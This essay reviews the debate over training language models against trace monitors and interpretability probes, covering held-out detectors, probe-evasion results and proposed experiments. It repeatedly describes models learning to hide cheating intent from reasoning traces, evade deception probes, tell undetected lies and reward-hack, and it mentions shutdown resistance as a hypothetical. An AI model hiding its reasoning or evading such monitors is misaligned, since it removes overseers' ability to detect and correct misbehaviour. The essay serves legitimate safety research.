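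The ban is hard to keep even for a developer who never puts a detector in the reward. Suppose a team uses a trace monitor to find loopholes in its training tasks and patches the ones it finds. Only the loopholes the monitor missed remain, so further training favours exploiting them. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility but had found no evidence of it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* describes how the effect could build up over many rounds. Each round removes the misbehaviour that detectors catch, further training for capability produces more, and the best-hidden misbehaviour survives. The post proposes requiring companies that train on interpretability to publish the earlier version of the model too.

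Mowshowitz's rule goes further than the evidence behind it. OpenAI itself hopes, in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, that later research will find a safe way to optimise traces. The experiment may also have made evasion unusually easy. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a LessWrong post, credits the commenter Josh Levy with pointing out that the monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions. The model only had to keep its intent out of the trace. If the monitor had also had access to the code edits, solving the task honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

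The rule also treats training on outputs as safe, although a penalty on outputs can change the trace too. The alignment researcher John Wentworth is more consistent. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he also objects to optimising against detectors of bad outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to see.

### Nanda's case for doing the research

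In early 2026 the argument turned to Goodfire, the interpretability company that ran the experiment on correcting false claims. One LessWrong discussion, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, called Goodfire's work an example of the forbidden technique. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied to this kind of criticism in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026).

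Nanda says he doesn't know whether training frontier models this way would do more good than harm, but thinks it would be a mistake not to find out. Some goals may be much easier to specify from a model's internals, such as doing the right thing for the right reasons and not only because the model knows it is in training. A grader that sees only the output gives the same score whichever reason the model had. He also thinks critics hold training on internals to a standard they don't apply to other training, since all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour.

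He uses "training on internals" to mean either putting a probe in the loss or the reward, or changing the activations directly, for example by deleting the direction that represents an unwanted concept. He worries more about versions of any of these methods that regularly refit the interpretability tool. He expects refitting to make the training more effective, but it might also produce a model whose representations no probe can read. If the probe is frozen, he thinks researchers could probably just fit another one afterwards.

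A commenter asked why refitting should be worse, reasoning that if a model has changed its encoding once and a linear probe can still find it, a linear probe may well find the next encoding too. Nanda answered that repeated refitting puts much more pressure on the encoding to become unreadable altogether. So far, experiments with refitted probes support his guess about effectiveness more than his fear that models would become unreadable, since new linear probes still worked on the language models after training.

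He also thinks the purpose of the training matters. Using internals to stop a model from cluttering its code with needless error handling seems harmless to him, but using them to prevent reward hacking might damage researchers' ability to detect deception in general. He is most hopeful about cases where the model can learn the task in a good way or a bad way. Gradient descent tends to take the easiest route, so the intervention only has to be harder to break than the good solution is to learn. It has to be much more robust if breaking it is the only way for the model to do well.

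Nanda's argument about which solution training reaches first is close to what Mowshowitz says about the order in which a model finds its options. But Mowshowitz's argument is about what happens if training continues, and the two differ over how long the good solution stays the easiest.

### Objections in the comments

Bronson Schoen, a commenter on the post, denied that critics apply a double standard. He considers a held-out detector essential, meaning one that developers don't train against. If they train on behaviour, they can look for its causes in the trace, and if the trace looks suspicious they can check the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing further back to check, and the activations may have become misleading.

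Nanda replied that "internals" covers many tools, which may not all fail together. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes or probes for a different concept might still work. Developers can also check the model's outputs. A hidden test suite can catch a cheating program regardless of how training has changed the activations, so Schoen's objection is strongest for misbehaviour that leaves no visible result.

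Schoen also worried about the burden of proof. He expects companies to adopt any useful method unless somebody has already shown that it causes obfuscation. Nanda thought that showing obfuscation would be easy, and that he could get a junior researcher to do it. But he added that to settle the matter, researchers would also have to show either that the training had failed at its purpose or that the interpretability tool it broke was useful and important. He doubts that any lie detector is yet good enough to rely on.

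He also argued that the research poses little immediate risk, because frontier developers would find it painful to add model internals to their training systems. A commenter thought that adding a probe to the reward would take at most a few days. Nanda conceded that this version would be only "fairly annoying", since the developer could run each finished text through the model again and apply the probe then. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private beta of a training platform, Silico, and said it had reproduced its probe-reward method there. So technical inconvenience seems a weak safeguard, at least for that method.

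The same commenter guessed that using a probe's score as a reward would do more damage than training through the probe's gradient. Gradient training would probably break that probe and little else, they thought, while reinforcement learning would teach the model to avoid triggering probes in general. This is plausible, because a probe reward mainly changes the text the model writes, and every probe on the model reads activations produced by that text. A euphemism that gets past one probe may also get past others fitted to similar examples. If gradient training instead changes how the model encodes the same information, a new probe can often read it.

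However, gradients do wider damage than the guess implies. When Goodfire's researchers trained through a probe on one layer, probes fitted to many other layers of the original model also lost accuracy. The commenter then argued against the guess that developers have long used reward models ending in a linear layer, which is much like a probe, and nothing terrible seems to have happened to interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network that reads finished text, so it is more like a probe on a frozen copy than one on the model in training. Nobody appears to have compared reward and gradient training on the same set of held-out probes. Nanda replied that he would rather do the experiment than guess.

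### Keeping some detectors out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed the shoggoth and face, gave a narrower rule in a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on traces, because good behaviour in training is only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. In his view, developers need some held-out test of what the model is really thinking, and they must not train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it". He thinks the trace is the best candidate, and would ideally keep several tests.

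Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* explains why holding a test out matters so much. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer trains models with different ideas and rejects those that fail, half of the models that pass are aligned:

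0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 50%

If the developer includes the test in the loss instead, and a small change to the weights is enough to evade it, MacDermott expects the figure to stay near 10%, because every model then passes and passing no longer provides evidence.

Only 18% of models pass in this example, so a developer who rejects the rest has to train between five and six on average. A commenter also objected that training ideas probably succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. If the first fails and the second passes, the chance is only 10%, and if the first two fail and the third passes, it is about 1%, so a developer who keeps training until a model passes may end up with a misaligned one that passed by chance.

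*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the opposite case, since a test used only to reject models does nothing to improve them. It argues that if alignment is fairly easy and values become harder to change as training goes on, developers should steer the model towards good values early.

Kokotajlo's rule is meant to get both benefits. Suppose, for example, that training on one test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, and that a second test is equally accurate, with errors independent of the first test's.

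| How the developer uses the tests | Aligned before checking | Aligned among models that pass | Models trained per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out the only test | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Train on the only test | 40% | 40% | 1 |
| Hold out both tests | 10% | 90% | 11 |
| Train on one and hold out the other | 40% | 86% | 2.4 |
| The same, but the held-out test now passes half of misaligned models | 40% | 55% | 1.5 |

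Training on the first test and holding out the other gives nearly as much confidence as holding out both, with about a fifth of the training. The case for training on the first test depends on the 40% figure, which is invented. The bottom row shows how much of the benefit disappears if the held-out test also gets worse.

### Detectors that fail together

Two detectors can miss the same lies even before any training. Suppose a probe and a trace monitor each catch 80 of 100 lies. If their mistakes are independent, the monitor catches 16 of the 20 lies that the probe misses. If 15 lies escape both, it catches only 5 of those 20. Training against the probe will tend to leave the lies that the probe misses, so in the second case the monitor catches 25% of the lies that remain, although it caught 80% of the full set. MacDermott suggests that a few decent detectors could together be as good as one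 very good one, but only if they are independent.

Researchers can measure detectors' shared blind spots before training if they have correctly labelled examples. Predicting whether the detectors will get worse together is harder, because the examples come from the model before training, and the trained model may lie in ways they don't cover. Probes on neighbouring layers are an obvious risk because they read much the same information. A probe and a trace monitor seem less alike, but both depend on the text, and researchers who removed the words that give a behaviour away found that probes became less accurate. A model that learns to leave those words out could weaken both detectors at once.

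One commenter on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* observed that developers may not know whether a detector is a valid held-out test, because it might be closely correlated with those used in training. The post is more optimistic. It proposes training against many different detectors, so that the easiest ways to fool one would trigger another. It also argues that held-out tests could acceptably be more similar to the training signals if this allowed developers to remove more misbehaviour. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which evading an output monitor and a trace monitor together was harder for a model than evading either alone. But if a model does learn to evade every detector in a varied training set, a held-out detector similar to any of them is unlikely to reveal it.

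A held-out test also has to be kept out of training. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed traces to graders. According to Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4's traces were also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Developers also train on traces deliberately. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to imitate traces that reason about safety rules. A commenter with access to a version of o3 from before its safety training reported that the earlier version's traces lacked the extreme repetition seen in the final model. This doesn't prove that the safety training caused the repetition, but it makes it harder to treat the traces of such models as an untouched test.

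### Probes and traces as training targets

Some defenders of training on internals still oppose training on traces. Their best argument is that researchers can make new probes: they can fit them on different data or layers, keep some out of training, and fit more to the finished model. But if training moves a plan from the trace into the activations, no other trace monitor will find it, because they all read the same trace.

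Defenders also argue that training on internals risks less than training on traces. People can read traces directly but can't read raw activations, so breaking a probe doesn't take away something that human auditors were using. Nanda similarly calls traces easy to read and clearly useful, and says that internals haven't yet proved important for much besides catching misuse.

But a probe penalty also changes the text that people read. Defenders reply that readers can spot the evasive texts seen so far fairly easily, though this isn't true of all of them. Cundy and Gleave's dishonest model told undetected lies in varied and natural language, so a person who didn't know the background facts would have had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

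Fitting new probes also depends partly on the text, because researchers need to know which examples are deceptive. Sometimes they can label examples by checking the behaviour itself, as with a program that fails hidden tests. But if the evidence of deception is a plan in the trace, a probe penalty that makes traces less explicit also makes it harder to label examples for the next probe. Probes therefore have the largest advantage when misbehaviour is visible, which is also when developers need them least.

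The risk of training on traces also depends on how the reward on traces relates to the reward on outputs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the abstract of a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, which found that traces became less monitorable when the two rewards conflicted. The paper's framework predicts that unrelated rewards have no effect on monitorability and that rewards pulling in the same direction improve it. For example, a penalty for mentioning a cheat conflicts with a task reward that cheating increases, while a reward for clear writing usually doesn't conflict with the task reward. A penalty based on a deception probe could conflict with the task reward in the same way as the penalty for mentioning a cheat, so the conflict may matter more than whether the detector reads text or activations.

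The value of keeping reasoning traces untouched by training may also change. The Frontier Model Forum says that trace monitoring works best for harms that need complex reasoning, misses harms that don't, and may eventually fail on advanced models that learn to hide their intentions. If traces become less informative, as OpenAI has reported for its newest flagship model, auditors will have to rely more on internals. Developers who had already trained on their probes would then have given up a detector when it was becoming more valuable.

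### How much of the model's thinking the detector captures

Another view on LessWrong is that the answer depends on what the probe tracks. If it tracks a by-product of deception, such as a typical phrase or one of several redundant encodings, the model can evade it with little loss of performance. If it tracks something the model needs to plan the deception, evading it means planning less well. Suppose lying earns 0.3 more reward than honesty. Learning to disguise the lie is then worthwhile if the resulting loss of performance reduces reward by 0.05, but not if it reduces reward by 0.4.

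The contributor who made this argument expected a linear probe to fail against a model that resists shutdown because staying on serves its other goals. He thought a method that captured the deep structure of the model's reasoning might keep working if it was used early in training. But he also thought almost nobody who trains on interpretability has good reason to believe their detector captures that structure.

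In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes says he thinks Mowshowitz is right about language models unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every problematic thought, which he calls a long shot. He sees more promise in systems that keep beliefs and desires separate, as he thinks the human brain does. People feel compassion when they believe a friend is suffering, so something in the brain must detect that belief and turn it into a reward. The reward changes what they want, but their beliefs still depend on the evidence. In a machine built this way, the reward could not directly corrupt the beliefs that the detector reads.

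Byrnes later added that the reward would still reinforce any deceptive plan that the system happened to try and the detector missed, as it does with a probe on a frozen copy. Language models also don't separate beliefs from desires. A commenter suggested using the reward to update only the weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights may not exist.

### Evidence that would change minds

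Opponents of training on internals would have most reason to reconsider after a successful long run on a capable model that could benefit from misbehaving. Short runs can't test Mowshowitz's prediction of late evasion, because he expects them to go well. Researchers would need to measure misbehaviour separately from the probe and keep training well after the probe's readings stopped improving. Mowshowitz's prediction would look much weaker if the model stayed honest, and if trace monitors and old probes kept out of training still caught planted cases at a low false positive rate.

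Nanda has in effect named two results that would count against his side. One is training that fails at its purpose but makes the detector show success. The other is training that breaks an interpretability tool auditors need, which no experiment can show until such a tool exists. If a probe or similar method reliably exposed hidden goals that trace monitors and behavioural tests had missed, damaging it would be much more harmful.

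To test Kokotajlo's rule, developers could measure what share of the misbehaviour missed by the training detector the held-out detector catches, before and after training. If that share stays high for some pairs of detectors, developers would know which pairs to use. Holding a detector out offers much less protection than the rule assumes if the share falls for every pair.

To compare probes and traces directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same task, penalising one with a probe and the other with an equally accurate trace monitor. They would stop when both copies misbehaved equally often, then have the same people and the same newly fitted probes look for the remaining misbehaviour in each. If people missed as much in the probe-trained copy's traces as in the other copy's, the claim that probes are safer to train against would lose much of its support.
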